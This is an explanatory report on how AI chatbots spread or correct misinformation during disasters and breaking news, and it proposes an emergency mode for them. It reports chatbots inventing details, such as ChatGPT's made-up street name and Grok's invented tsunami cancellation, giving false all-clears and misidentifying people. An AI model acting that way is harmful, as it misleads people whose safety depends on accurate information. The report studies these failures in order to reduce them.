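Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok misidentified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. Grok and ChatGPT also said a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv, and ChatGPT added details that sounded invented, including a street name and the date on which an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted the footage. Gemini 3.1 Pro said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated.

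Publishing a fact check often helped correct chatbots' answers. All three chatbots that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane corrected themselves. Grok had accepted an AI-generated image of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity, but it later rejected the image and cited Full Fact's article. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept calling the market fire AI-generated, and Grok kept accepting a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok also corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but made another by denying that he was the mayor.

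If the list of later errors is complete, the chatbots corrected 54 of the 60 wrong answers. That number may be too high, because Full Fact describes only ten of these corrections individually and writes that the chatbots corrected themselves "in some cases", which suggests a share lower than 90%. Full Fact also does not give the total number of questions, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

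The test also can't show how many answers were fixed because of Full Fact. Another outlet may have debunked the same claim in the meantime, and a chatbot can change its answer from one day to the next for no clear reason. The best evidence of Full Fact's influence comes from the new answers that cited its fact-check. A stronger test would also repeat questions about claims that nobody had checked yet, to see how often answers improve anyway.

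OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developers' interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT app, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures themselves. Google also objected to the interface and said the Gemini models tested were out of date. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. However, Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the results, and by then the fact-checks were online. Google's check therefore suggests that corrections eventually reach Gemini, but it does not show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

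A chatbot that answers a question correctly may not do so later. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in policy. The questions covered subjects that change slowly, such as voter ID, which gives chatbots far more time to pick up new information than they would have during a flood.

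### Grok and Factnameh in the 2026 Iran war

A correction can reach a chatbot's answers much faster when a fact-checker is already working on the event. Factnameh checks claims about Iran in Persian. ASL19 counted how often Grok named Factnameh in public replies around the start of the war on February 28, 2026. There were 3 mentions on February 27, 147 the next day and 214 on March 1. By April 8, when a ceasefire began, there had been 560 mentions in 17 languages.

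Almost two thirds of those 560 mentions came in the first two days of the war, so Grok was finding and using Factnameh's work within a day, when reliable information is scarcest. The languages matter too, because few people outside Iran could have read the original articles.

The most frequent subject was a missile strike on a girls' school in the southern city of Minab on February 28, which killed 160 children and five staff members, according to ASL19. Real footage of the school spread online, and some posts claimed it came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh started checking the footage within hours and traced key videos to the school. Grok repeatedly cited that work in its replies. This correction confirmed a real attack, so a chatbot that relied only on debunkings would have missed it.

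The mentions show that Grok used Factnameh, but its answers could still be wrong, because a reply can name a good source and misreport it. ASL19 did not score the replies for accuracy, though it acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. ASL19 also has a stake in the result, since it calls Factnameh's website "our website" and argues that fact-checkers should make their work easier for chatbots to find.

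The number is also small relative to Grok's output. During the shorter war of June 2025, Grok wrote about 130,000 posts related to the conflict in four days. If it posted at anything close to that rate in 2026, Factnameh appeared in well under 1% of its replies about the war. Full Fact's results from the same war are consistent with this, since Grok treated a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real.

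ASL19 recommends that fact-checkers test whether their sites allow AI crawlers, and that they use ClaimReview, a standard format for labeling claims and verdicts so that software can read them. Both steps take little effort, but neither would do much to improve a page's ranking or how a model reads it.

### Giving the model the right evidence

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing how well a chatbot would do if the first four steps worked perfectly. The researchers gave 15 language models more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, and asked for each claim's rating on the site's six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

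They scored the models with a measure called macro F1. For each of the six ratings, let P be the share of the model's uses of that rating that were correct, and R the share of claims deserving the rating that received it. Then:

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average F1 score across the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3.

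The researchers then built a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, software found the most similar summaries and gave them to the model. This raised macro F1 by 233% on average. The best standard model's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average.

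Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which makes the gain less surprising. The right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so a model could score well by finding the matching claim and copying its rating. That would be a flaw in a study of independent judgment, but passing a correction on to a reader mostly requires copying a sound verdict accurately.

Ordinary web search also raised GPT-4o's score, by 0.50, and the curated summaries added another 0.16. GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in only 46% of its answers, although all the articles were on the web. Google's search-enabled models hardly cited anything and gained nothing from search. Companies have since replaced these models, so the gap between open search and a curated collection is probably smaller now.

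DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, and they warn that performance on it may be worse. The database worked because PolitiFact had already checked the claims. At 4:10 p.m., even a perfect database would contain at most Cedar Dam's location and the operator's telephone number.

### People who already have the wrong answer

Faster indexing helps only those who have not asked yet. In the spring 2025 data on Grok, the median request to verify a post came six hours after the post, while the median false rumor on Twitter had taken over 14 hours to settle. If requests tail off at a steady rate, the share of people who ask within t hours is:

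1 − 2^(−t/6)

By hour 14, 80% of people have already asked. If publishing, crawling and ranking the correction take another two hours, that share rises to 84%. Removing the two-hour delay would give the correct answer to 4 more people in every 100, but 80 would still have asked too early.

These medians come from different years and different rumors, and many of the early answers were probably right or suitably hedged. But the calculation suggests that reaching people who have already asked would bring the larger gain.

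A chatbot's public reply has some chance of being corrected. Other users can see it and object in the same thread, where later readers will find both the mistake and the correction. Grok withdrew its cyclone claim about Bondi Beach after such a challenge. Officials and journalists can also see the error and complain about it.

A correction depends on somebody noticing the error. Community Notes seldom covers replies, which is how Grok's answers are posted. Among 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, Wack and Warren found just one with a displayed note. A correction in the thread also doesn't reach someone who saw only a screenshot of the first answer.

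In a private chat, no outsider can point out a wrong answer, and it stays unchanged in the user's history. Asking again would trigger a new search, but someone who was told at 3:30 that the warning was over has no reason to ask again.

No major chatbot appears to notify people when an earlier answer proves wrong, mark old answers as expired or publish a log of its corrections. The nearest product is Google's "information agents", which monitor news sites, blogs and social posts for a subject the user chooses and send an update when something changes. 9to5Google (2026) gives apartment listings as an example. Android Authority says the updates arrive through the Google app for AI Ultra subscribers. Someone below Cedar Dam could use such an agent to hear about the inspection, but they would have to request the updates in advance, and the people who most need a correction believe the matter is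 settled.

Social networks already send users something closer to a correction notice. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later receives a Community Note, once the note has been displayed for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). In July 2026 Musk announced that these notices would become direct messages. Meta has tested similar notifications, according to heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications*.

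The waiting period makes X's version far too slow for an emergency. The median note appears 21 hours after the post, so a typical notice would arrive almost two days after the post. People who only read the post get no notice. But the feature shows that a company can keep track of who encountered a claim and contact them later.

### What newsrooms do

Newspapers have long corrected their mistakes by changing the article and adding a note that states what was wrong. Anyone who returns to the page can see the change, and outsiders can count how often an organization gets things wrong. The International Fact-Checking Network goes further and requires its members to disclose their correction policies.

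Newsrooms' corrections seldom reach the people who read the first version of a story, because a newspaper usually does not know who they were. A chatbot company often knows who received the original answer because it stores the conversation, so it could do better than a newspaper at reaching the people who most need the correction.

Notifying users of a correction would be harder than correcting an article, because a chatbot may have given thousands of differently worded answers, some wrong, some right and some properly hedged. Software would have to find the answers that made the false claim, and scanning private conversations to do so would worry many users. People would also start ignoring the notices if they got one for every revised death toll.

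A company could begin with the few claims that affect what people do, such as whether an evacuation order is in force. The notice to someone who went home because of a false all-clear could be short: "At 3:30 I told you that the tsunami warning was over. That was wrong. The warning is still in force, so return to high ground." The company would need to check the issuing agency's page before sending it, because a mistaken correction would reach everyone at once.

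## Chatbots built for emergencies

An emergency agency can build its own chatbot instead of relying on ChatGPT or Grok to find its latest warning. It can restrict the chatbot to documents that staff have approved or to a live connection to official data. Such a chatbot answers a limited range of questions and refers people to a web page, a phone line or a member of staff for the rest. It never searches social media, so it can't pick up rumors there, but it also can't answer questions that the agency's material doesn't cover.

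### California's wildfire chatbot

In May 2025 Cal Fire, which coordinates California's response to wildfires, added a chatbot named Ask CAL FIRE to its website. The chatbot would offer "near-real-time emergency information" in 70 languages, according to *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (Governor of California, 2025). Its answers came from that website and the agency's site on preparing for fires.

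Reporters from the news organization CalMatters tested the chatbot a month later by asking whether the Ranch Fire, which had burned 4,293 acres in San Bernardino County, was contained. It replied that the "latest" update, from June 10, put containment at 50%. That update was six days old, and the true figure was 85%. The error was fairly harmless because the fire was more under control than the answer suggested, but an equally outdated answer about a new fire could omit six days of the fire's growth.

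Small changes in wording also changed the answers. The chatbot answered "What should I have in my evacuation kit?" with a list, but when asked about a "go bag" or a "fire preparedness kit," it gave only a link or replied that it wasn't sure.

The chatbot could not provide evacuation orders. Law enforcement issues those orders in California, so they were not in Cal Fire's material. A family preparing to evacuate has no reason to know how government offices divide this work.

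A Cal Fire spokesman told CalMatters that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should say there don't appear to be any. That would be a good answer if the chatbot were connected to every county's orders, but without evacuation data it would be a false all-clear. Until Cal Fire connects the chatbot to those orders, the safe reply is "I can't see evacuation orders, so check with the sheriff."

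About four people tested the chatbot before its launch, using questions they expected the public to ask. Cal Fire was already changing some answers by mid-June, so the chatbot may do better now.

In *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk*, the think tank R Street Institute argues that Cal Fire didn't need a chatbot. It recommends automatic containment updates, a connection to the counties' evacuation data, and a page of approved answers about supplies. It also blames a 2023 order by Governor Newsom that encouraged agencies to try AI, though Cal Fire says the chatbot was unrelated to it. The technical criticism is sound, since a chatbot can't be more current than the data behind it. But the recommended improvements would also have fixed most of the chatbot's faults, so they are a weak argument against having one.

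### With and without official alerts

An independent researcher tested his weather assistant, Stormwise, during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, and compared it with a version that had no access to official alerts. That version reported no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) tested how often this happens. Fadurudeen saved real alerts over several days in October 2026 and replayed them through different versions of the system, all using the same Claude model. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 in places with none.

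| Version | Implied there was no danger during an alert | Raised any alarm without an alert | Raised at least a "moderate" alarm without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and full instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts and basic instructions | 0% | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, basic instructions | 37.7% | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% | 100% | 46.9% |

Without the alerts, the model often described dangerous days as calm and quiet days as risky, so the level of risk it described was a poor guide to actual conditions.

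Telling the model to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not solve the problem. Only 12 of the 69 answers included the disclosure, and 31 (44.9%) still implied no danger, up from 37.7%, though that rise could easily be chance. An agency that wants a reliable disclosure should probably have ordinary software add it whenever the alert feed is down, rather than leave it to the model.

The alerts alone were not enough either. With basic instructions, the model usually raised an alarm on a quiet day, though nearly always a "minor" one. After Fadurudeen added a sentence telling it to state plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, the share of quiet cases with an alarm fell from 87.5% to 31.3%.

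Stormwise handles one kind of missing data well. The National Weather Service does not cover other countries. For a foreign city, the software therefore sends the model a message that the location is unsupported instead of an empty list of alerts, which would suggest that there is no danger.

The weather service sometimes broadcasts test warnings, and Stormwise did not check the label that distinguishes them from real ones. All ten "tsunami" cases in an early version of the data were tests. The full version of Stormwise also returned nothing in three of the 69 alert cases, apparently because the answers exceeded a length limit. These were among the more complicated cases, where people would most need an answer.

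Fadurudeen built the system and judged all the answers himself. He first classed 6 of the full version's 66 answers as falsely reassuring, but classed none that way after he wrote more detailed categories. Three of those answers still downplayed an alert. The data also contained almost no tornado or hurricane warnings. Still, a few disputed labels can't explain the difference between 0 of 66 and 26 of 69 with the same basic instructions.

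### When everyone gets the same answer

Advice based on correct, current official data can still be bad if too many people follow it. Suppose 400 people live nearest to a school with 200 shelter places, and an arena farther away has 500. If an app tells all 400 that the school has room, the statement is true when they read it, but half of them will find the school full when they arrive.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *CrisisChat* describes a prototype chatbot of the same name that combines flood predictions with population data to estimate where people will go, including people who never use the chatbot. It then recommends shelters by weighing distance against expected crowding. A language model lets people ask in their own words instead of choosing from a menu.

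The chatbot can redirect only the people who use it. If 40 of the 400 use it, it can send all 40 to the arena, but 160 people will still be turned away from the school. Half of the 400 would have to use it and follow its advice for no one to be turned away.

The prototype covers only shelter recommendations during floods, and the team is looking for money to continue. A later version could accept users' photo reports of blocked roads, check them and pass them to emergency managers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does not explain what the chatbot does if a shelter closes unexpectedly or the flood prediction is out of date. The chatbot's recommendations depend on forecasts of flooding and crowds, so it should at least give the time of its latest data.

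### Japan's disaster chatbot on LINE

Japan has a chatbot that can ask for missing information. After the 2011 earthquake, the government research institute NICT built software to find and summarize disaster reports on Twitter. Officials used the software after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake and the 2017 floods in northern Kyushu, but it could work only with what people happened to post.

NICT and its partners began developing SOCDA, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE, in 2018. SOCDA messages residents to ask whether they can see any damage. They reply with a description, a location and perhaps a photograph, and the system maps the reports for officials. Kiyonori Ohtake of NICT, writing for the ITU Association of Japan (2021), compares the residents to active sensors because the system can question them even about damage that happened overnight.

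SOCDA could help settle rumors. A slide from Japan's Cabinet Office lists evidence for judging whether rumors are false as one of the things SOCDA's analysis should provide. If a post claimed that a bridge had fallen, officials could ask people who live beside it, though the replies would still be unverified.

About 10,000 people took part in a drill with SOCDA in Kobe in January 2020, and 13,000 joined another a year later. According to NICT's *防災チャットボットSOCDA （ソクダ）*, reports SOCDA gathered after an earthquake off Fukushima and during heavy rain in 2021 revealed widespread water supply problems and gave officials exact locations and pictures.

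SOCDA handles crowded shelters differently from CrisisChat. In a trial in Kanagawa Prefecture, residents entered where they lived and where they planned to shelter. Weathernews (2021), one of the developers, explains that officials could then see which shelters were likely to fill up and open temporary ones nearby. The chatbot also shows whether shelters are free or full, which helps only if someone keeps this information up to date.

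Ohtake found that residents were reluctant to cooperate unless somebody clearly took responsibility for handling their messages. Someone who tells a government chatbot that they are trapped may assume help is on the way. *Leveraging LINE to Create a Sustainable Society Resilient to Disasters*, a page by LINE's operator, LY Corporation, advises local governments to explain which kinds of reports they can act on.

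The chatbot also needs a working phone network. In a government scenario for a major earthquake beneath Tokyo, power cuts shut down about half of the mobile base stations.

### Do people trust the advice and act on it?

*Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment, run in Florida in February and March 2024. In it, 441 residents imagined that a hurricane was coming and talked to a chatbot for at least five minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced, and played a member of a state emergency team. Some participants got a formal version and others a casual one with slang and emojis. For some Black and Hispanic participants, it also adapted its name and advice to their community.

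The formal version seemed more credible but less friendly to participants. People who found the chatbot credible were more likely to say they would look for official information and share what they had learned, and they felt better prepared. Friendliness was linked only to sharing, so the effects of the formal tone's higher credibility and lower friendliness on sharing almost canceled out. Cultural tailoring seemed to help mainly when participants noticed it.

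Zhao made a stronger claim in Lananna's *Can AI be used for crisis communication?*, saying that people were more likely to act after a formal message. But the experiment measured only intentions and confidence, and it had no comparison group that read an ordinary leaflet. Because the hurricane was invented, the experiment also couldn't test how the chatbot handled current information, although about half of the participants asked about forecasts or alerts.

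The researchers found a problem with referring people to human help. After a pilot test, they changed the chatbot's instructions so that it would focus on giving information rather than promise actions such as dialing 911.

A later study found no clear advantage for a chatbot over a plain web page. *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?* (Bruns, 2025) summarizes a conference talk by Shupei Yuan on the study. In the first of two experiments, 433 people saw flood advice modeled on a US government site. One version was a plain page, one had a comment box and one had a chatbot. People thought the chatbot version had a fairer process, which was associated with a lower sense of risk. They also thought its outcomes were less fair, which was associated with less willingness to evacuate. The chatbot's repetitive answers may have been responsible.

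The second experiment gave 190 people a different chatbot, designed to vary how fair it seemed, and found no significant effects. It had less than half as many participants as the first, so it could have missed a modest effect. The two experiments do not establish that chatbots discourage evacuation, but an agency should test for that before replacing a plain page that works.

Agencies also use AI to write emergency warnings. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast, an emergency manager in Alabama published an incorrect AI-generated graphic of where dangerous winds might strike. Most agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts told Bittle that many probably do anyway, partly because emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out information the public needs.

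Models can learn to write better warnings. *CrisiText* (2025) provides more than 100,000 example warnings for 13 kinds of emergency, with advice based on US government guidelines. It also includes over 300,000 deliberately worse versions, so that a model can learn from the contrast. But training on good wording would not have prevented the problem with the Alabama graphic, which matched the manager's request but contained inaccurate weather information.

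Readers may even prefer AI's wording. In February 2025, researchers in Austin, Texas, ran AI-written and human-written emergency preparedness ads on Facebook. The AI-written ads caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human-written ads made people feel safer, according to Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025). Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, points out that people who feel safe may not bother to prepare. Clicks, comments and likes on the ads can't show whether anyone prepared.

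People may trust a disaster warning less when they know it comes from an AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China, who trusted government warnings more than AI ones. Trust and willingness to take precautions rose further when the two agreed. When they conflicted, people tended to follow the more serious warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If people behave this way in a real disaster, an AI's false all-clear would do limited harm to those who had also seen the official warning, but an AI's false alarm could still lead people to evacuate.

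### The rumor that nobody has vetted

Suppose the county below Cedar Dam has its own chatbot, and a resident has just read a neighbor's post that the dam has failed. The chatbot will not repeat the post as fact, but it can report the flood warning and tell people on low ground to move uphill. It can't tell the resident that all the reports come from one person, or that an inspector is on the way, unless the county has added those facts to the chatbot's material. If it replies only that it has no information about a failure, some people will take that as a denial.

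The county can prepare answers to some rumors before a storm, but not to questions such as whether a particular dam is still standing. The rumor about immigration checks at shelters has returned with later hurricanes, so officials could approve an answer before the next one and confirm it when the shelters open.

The questions people ask a chatbot could help officials respond to new rumors. Cal Fire already studies what people ask its chatbot. If 50 residents ask within ten minutes whether a dam has failed, a duty officer could call the dam's operator and add a reply for everyone who asks later. This would be hard to staff, because agencies have the fewest people to spare when the questions arrive.

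Even a good emergency chatbot helps only people who remember to use it. Very few people turn first to any chatbot when news breaks, and an agency's own chatbot is likely to attract only a fraction of them. The Red Cross had a chatbot named Clara during the COVID-19 pandemic but has since taken it offline. Kobe's larger drill reached 13,000 people in a city of about 1.5 million. Putting the chatbot inside LINE helps because many people in Japan already have the app, but they still have to add the disaster account.

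When disaster strikes the Japanese city of Rikuzentakata, its AI system phones all registered residents at once, gives them evacuation instructions and asks whether they are leaving, where they are and whether they are hurt. It turns their spoken replies into text, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan firms look to AI to bolster disaster prevention and mitigation*. Residents have to register beforehand, but in an emergency they only have to answer the phone.

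## Special rules for chatbots during an emergency

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini already have users when a disaster begins. But searching widely and giving a definite verdict, which suit a chatbot on an ordinary day, can do harm when the facts change by the hour. A company could therefore give its chatbot an emergency mode, a temporary set of stricter rules for its sources, wording and refusals.

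The design has four parts: a trigger that turns the mode on, a scope that limits it to certain questions, rules that change the answers, and an exit that returns the chatbot to normal.

### What companies have tried

In 2021 Google announced that it had trained its search engine to detect when a topic was changing quickly and a range of sources had not yet covered it. Google gave the example of a search for a UFO filmed traveling at 106 mph. It showed a notice with the results saying that reliable sources can take time to add information and suggesting that users check back later. The notice appeared first in English in the United States.

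This kind of trigger needs no official alert, so it could also work for an attack or an accident. But the notice doesn't change the search results. That may be enough on a search page, where readers can compare the links. A chatbot combines the results into one answer, so it has to change what it writes as well as show a notice.

Google said in May 2024 that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news, and the Reuters Institute described a similar practice in 2026. In 2024, Google also stopped Gemini from answering many election questions and sent people to Google Search instead. Such a rule suits elections much better than disasters because election dates are known in advance.

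Twitter and Meta have written crisis rules for their social networks, but these govern which posts people see, not how a chatbot should answer a question. Twitter introduced its crisis misinformation policy in May 2022, starting with the war in Ukraine. Once the company had evidence that a claim might be misleading, it would stop recommending posts that made the claim and put warnings on the most prominent ones. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and the company has since relied heavily on Community Notes. Meta wrote its crisis protocol after its Oversight Board asked in 2021 for a public policy on crises.

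Of the published rules described earlier, only Grok's mentioned fast-moving events. They encouraged wide searches of X, which bring more rumors into the answer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules cover uncertainty and honesty on any subject.

### Switching the mode on

An official alert is the simplest trigger for these rules. Software can read a flood warning within seconds, and the warning specifies the hazard and the area. But most shootings have no alert feed, and officials can be slow, as they were with the Chilean tsunami in 2010. The software also has to recognize test messages, which Stormwise failed to do.

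A surge in questions can show that something is wrong before any agency makes a statement. Mantzarlis considers a large number of replies asking Grok "is this true" a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, regardless of how Grok answers. Indicator runs a public tracker of such posts.

The hard part is setting the threshold. Suppose that people normally ask a chatbot 4 questions an hour about flooding in a particular place. If the questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, they follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k questions in an hour is:

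P(k) = 4^k × e^(−4) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718. The chances of 12 or more questions add up to 0.09%. At that rate, a system that checks 10,000 places every hour, or 240,000 a day, would switch on by mistake about 220 times a day. With a threshold of 20 questions, it would do so less than once a year.

Real questions come in clusters because one heavy shower can prompt many people to ask, so there would be more mistakes than this. The higher threshold could also miss a flood in a small village, which might never produce 20 questions even with water coming into the houses.

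People can recognize events that a formula wasn't written to cover. The *Crisis response protocol* (2026) from Ofcom, the communications regulator, sets out measures for social networks and similar services in Britain. It suggests signs that a company could watch, including information from police and civil emergency bodies, news reports, warnings from other services and sudden increases in user complaints. It also recommends a crisis team with members senior enough to make quick decisions. A large company can staff such a team around the clock, but the team will probably notice a fire in Los Angeles sooner than one in a mountain village.

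A sensible arrangement would let software switch the mode on and require a person to confirm it within half an hour. A mistake would do little harm if the mode covered only one kind of question about one place. For example, if the software wrongly detected a flood, people in that county would get slightly more cautious answers about floods for up to 30 minutes.

### Limiting the mode to the right questions

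Emergency rules should apply based on the place the question is about, which may not be where the user is. A woman in Chicago may be asking about her father's street in Texas. During a flood, the rules also have to cover towns downstream that are still dry, because the water may reach them. If the question doesn't mention a place, the chatbot can ask for one.

Defining which topics a chatbot's emergency rules should cover is difficult. Beaty proposes a crisis mode for social networks that would slow the spread of posts with hazard words in the affected region, put official alerts at the top of searches and feeds, and require an extra click to repost unverified content. But a list of hazard words is a poor way to pick out the chatbot questions that need special rules. It would flag a student's question about the history of floods and miss someone in the affected area asking, "Can I drive to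 Mom's tonight?"

A language model can sort questions by meaning, though it will sometimes be wrong. A good fallback is to show the official alert above every answer that mentions the affected area, so that people whose questions are sorted incorrectly still see it.

The mode also needs a time limit. The safer option is to set a time, perhaps two hours ahead, when a person has to review the mode and decide whether to renew it. If a timer switched it off automatically, a storm that knocked out the alert feed would also end the stricter rules.

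### Five rules for the answers

| Rule | What it gains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Search official feeds and local newsrooms first | Fewer copied posts, fakes and jokes in the answer | The chatbot may miss a true first report from a bystander |
| Show the time of each important fact | Readers can recognize an old answer | A page's date may not be the date of the event |
| Identify nobody involved until there is confirmation | Fewer false accusations | The chatbot withholds a name that may already be everywhere |
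| Give an all-clear only after the issuing authority has | Removes what may be the most dangerous error | People wait longer when officials are slow |
| Mark each answer as expired after a short time | People stop relying on old answers | Someone who has lost phone service can't ask again |

The third rule would have prevented the false accusations after the Kirk shooting. Such rules usually cover only suspects and victims, but at Bondi Beach the rescuer was misidentified, so the rule should cover anyone involved.

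The rule also needs to define confirmation. A statement from the police, a court or the person's family would count, but a news article that cites a post would not. Confirmation can take days, as it did after the Kirk killing, and a chatbot that refused to guess for that long would annoy many users. It could still tell them that police had not named anyone, which is useful when a false name is circulating.

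Officials could make the all-clear rule easier to follow. Beaty wants them to announce an all-clear as deliberately as they issued the original warning, in a consistent style and with digitally signed content. A digital signature is a code that lets software check who issued a message and whether anyone has altered it. If warning centers signed every cancellation and chatbots refused to report unsigned ones, a chatbot could not pass on an invented cancellation like the one Grok reported during the Hawaii tsunami. Each message would also need a number and a time, because an old all-clear would still have a valid signature.

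The Hawaii messages also suggest how long an answer should be treated as current. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent ten in just over nine hours, or about one an hour. If they had been evenly spaced, an answer written at a random moment would have had a 25% chance of being followed by a new message within 15 minutes and a 50% chance within 30. Most messages only added readings, and just two changed the alert level, so the chance that an answer had the wrong alert level after 15 minutes was about 5.5%.

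A 15-minute limit seems reasonable for a hazard like this one. The limit applies to the chatbot's answer, not the warning. An expired answer should include a notice to ask again and to keep following the last official instruction in the meantime. This also helps anyone who has lost their connection.

### Switching the mode off

The five rules can end at different times. Answers can last longer once official updates slow to a few a day. The all-clear rule has to stay in force until the issuing authority cancels its last order. The rule about names may have to last for weeks if police are still looking for a suspect.

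A person should make these decisions, because software can't determine whether an agency has stopped posting updates because the danger is over or because its power is out. Ending the mode too early means people get ordinary answers while some roads are still under water. But if nobody ends it, hundreds of old emergencies will stay active and users will learn to ignore the warnings. Beaty likewise says the public can't live in a permanent red alert.

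Ofcom recommends that a service end its crisis protocol when the situation no longer meets the definition of a crisis or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and handle longer problems as part of normal operations. A 90-day limit is far too long to be useful in a flash flood, though it would suit the opening phase of a war.

Companies have a reason to end the mode early. Kim and colleagues found that people can be less willing to use a chatbot when it admits doubt. A stricter chatbot could also lose users to a competitor that answers more freely. Setting written conditions in advance for ending the mode would help. Ofcom also advises keeping a log of decisions, with the reasons, times and teams responsible. Staff can use the log afterward to check whether the signs they chose to watch led them to act in time, especially if they relied on news reports alone.

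### A flash flood, hour by hour

The following example uses an invented flood that begins on a Saturday in Brannock, a small riverside town. The chatbot uses a threshold of 20 questions an hour and a 15-minute limit on answers.

| Time | What happens | What the chatbot or its staff do |
|---|---|---|
| 5:00 p.m. | The weather service issues a flood watch for the county | The chatbot answers normally and shows the watch |
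| 6:10 p.m. | The river rises, and residents have asked 14 flood questions in an hour | Nothing changes, because the surge is below the threshold |
| 6:25 p.m. | The weather service issues a flash flood warning until 9:30 | The mode switches on for Brannock and two towns downstream |
| 6:40 p.m. | One resident posts that the Mill Street bridge has collapsed | The chatbot reports this as one unconfirmed post and tells people to avoid the bridge |
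| 6:50 p.m. | More rain falls upstream | An employee confirms the mode and sets a review for 8:50 |
| 7:20 p.m. | The county confirms the collapse | The chatbot states it as fact, with the source and time |
| 7:45 p.m. | The sheriff orders the east side to evacuate | The order comes first in every answer about the east side |
| 8:30 p.m. | Posts claim that the sheriff has let everyone go home | The chatbot checks the sheriff's page and answers that the order still applies |
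| 8:50 p.m. | The evacuation continues | The employee renews the mode |
| 9:30 p.m. | The flood warning expires | The chatbot reports this and adds that the evacuation order still applies |
| 11:15 p.m. | The sheriff lifts the order everywhere except Mill Street | The chatbot gives the all-clear, with the exception |
| Sunday, 9:00 a.m. | Posts name a camper who has supposedly drowned | The chatbot does not repeat the name |
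| Sunday, 4:00 p.m. | Official updates have slowed to a few a day | The employee ends the 15-minute limit and keeps the other rules |
| Tuesday | The family confirms the death, and the county reopens Mill Street | The employee ends the mode and starts a review |

By 6:10 the residents' questions already show that something is wrong, but the trigger doesn't activate for another 15 minutes, and the chatbot answers normally until then. A threshold of 12 questions would have caught the surge, but it would also have caused about 220 mistaken activations a day elsewhere. A company might accept that many if reaching the threshold only prompted an extra check of the alert feed and the local river gauges.

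The bridge example shows why bystanders' reports are valuable. The county confirms the collapse 40 minutes after the resident's post, and someone could drive into the river in that time. Telling people to avoid the bridge does little harm if the post turns out to be false, since most drivers can take another road or wait.

At 9:30 two official sources seem to disagree. The weather service is responsible for the warning and the sheriff for the evacuation order, so the warning can end while the evacuation order continues. A chatbot that treated the end of the warning as an all-clear would send people back almost two hours early. The rule has to apply to the warning and the evacuation order separately, and the software must record which office issued each.

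The design also depends on the chatbot reaching the sheriff's page at 8:30. If the page is down, the chatbot can only answer that the last order it found was a 7:45 evacuation order and that it can't check for a newer one, though this answer still leads to the right action.

The emergency mode does not cover some people at all. A truck driver 60 miles from Brannock might ask for the fastest route to the coast without mentioning the town, a flood or a bridge. If the chatbot plans a route through Brannock without checking for alerts along it, the emergency mode has not helped the driver.

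### Refuse, quote officials or answer openly?

The Brannock design combines three approaches that people often treat as alternatives: refusing all questions about an emergency and referring people to the authorities, answering only from official sources, and using all available information while showing how uncertain the chatbot is.

Refusing to answer has advantages that its critics tend to understate. A refusal can't endorse a rumor or invent a cancellation, and the rule is simple enough to work overnight without supervision. The agency's own page is also at least as current as any copy of it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants did better with no AI than with one that was wrong half the time, and a chatbot might be wrong that often about the newest rumors.

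However, people who get no answer may go back to the feeds that carried the rumor. A chatbot that refuses to answer also withholds facts that nobody disputes. A Brannock resident who asks at 6:30 should hear about the flood warning immediately, and one who speaks little English may need the chatbot to translate it.

Answering only from official sources solves that problem. Only the issuing agencies can say with authority whether a warning or an evacuation order is in force, and anyone can check a quotation against the original. Everyone would also get the same facts, whereas people who asked Grok about the Tel Aviv airport video got different answers. Fadurudeen's weather tests showed how much official alerts can reduce false reassurance.

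But officials can be slow or wrong, as they were with Houston's shelter rumor and Chile's tsunami, and they may also have something to hide. Spiro and Starbird argue in Issues in Science and Technology that rumors can be especially valuable when, for example, an energy company withholds information about pollution or a government agency covers up its own incompetence. They cite the branding expert Jean-Noël Kapferer, who sees rumors as a search for the truth rather than a departure from it.

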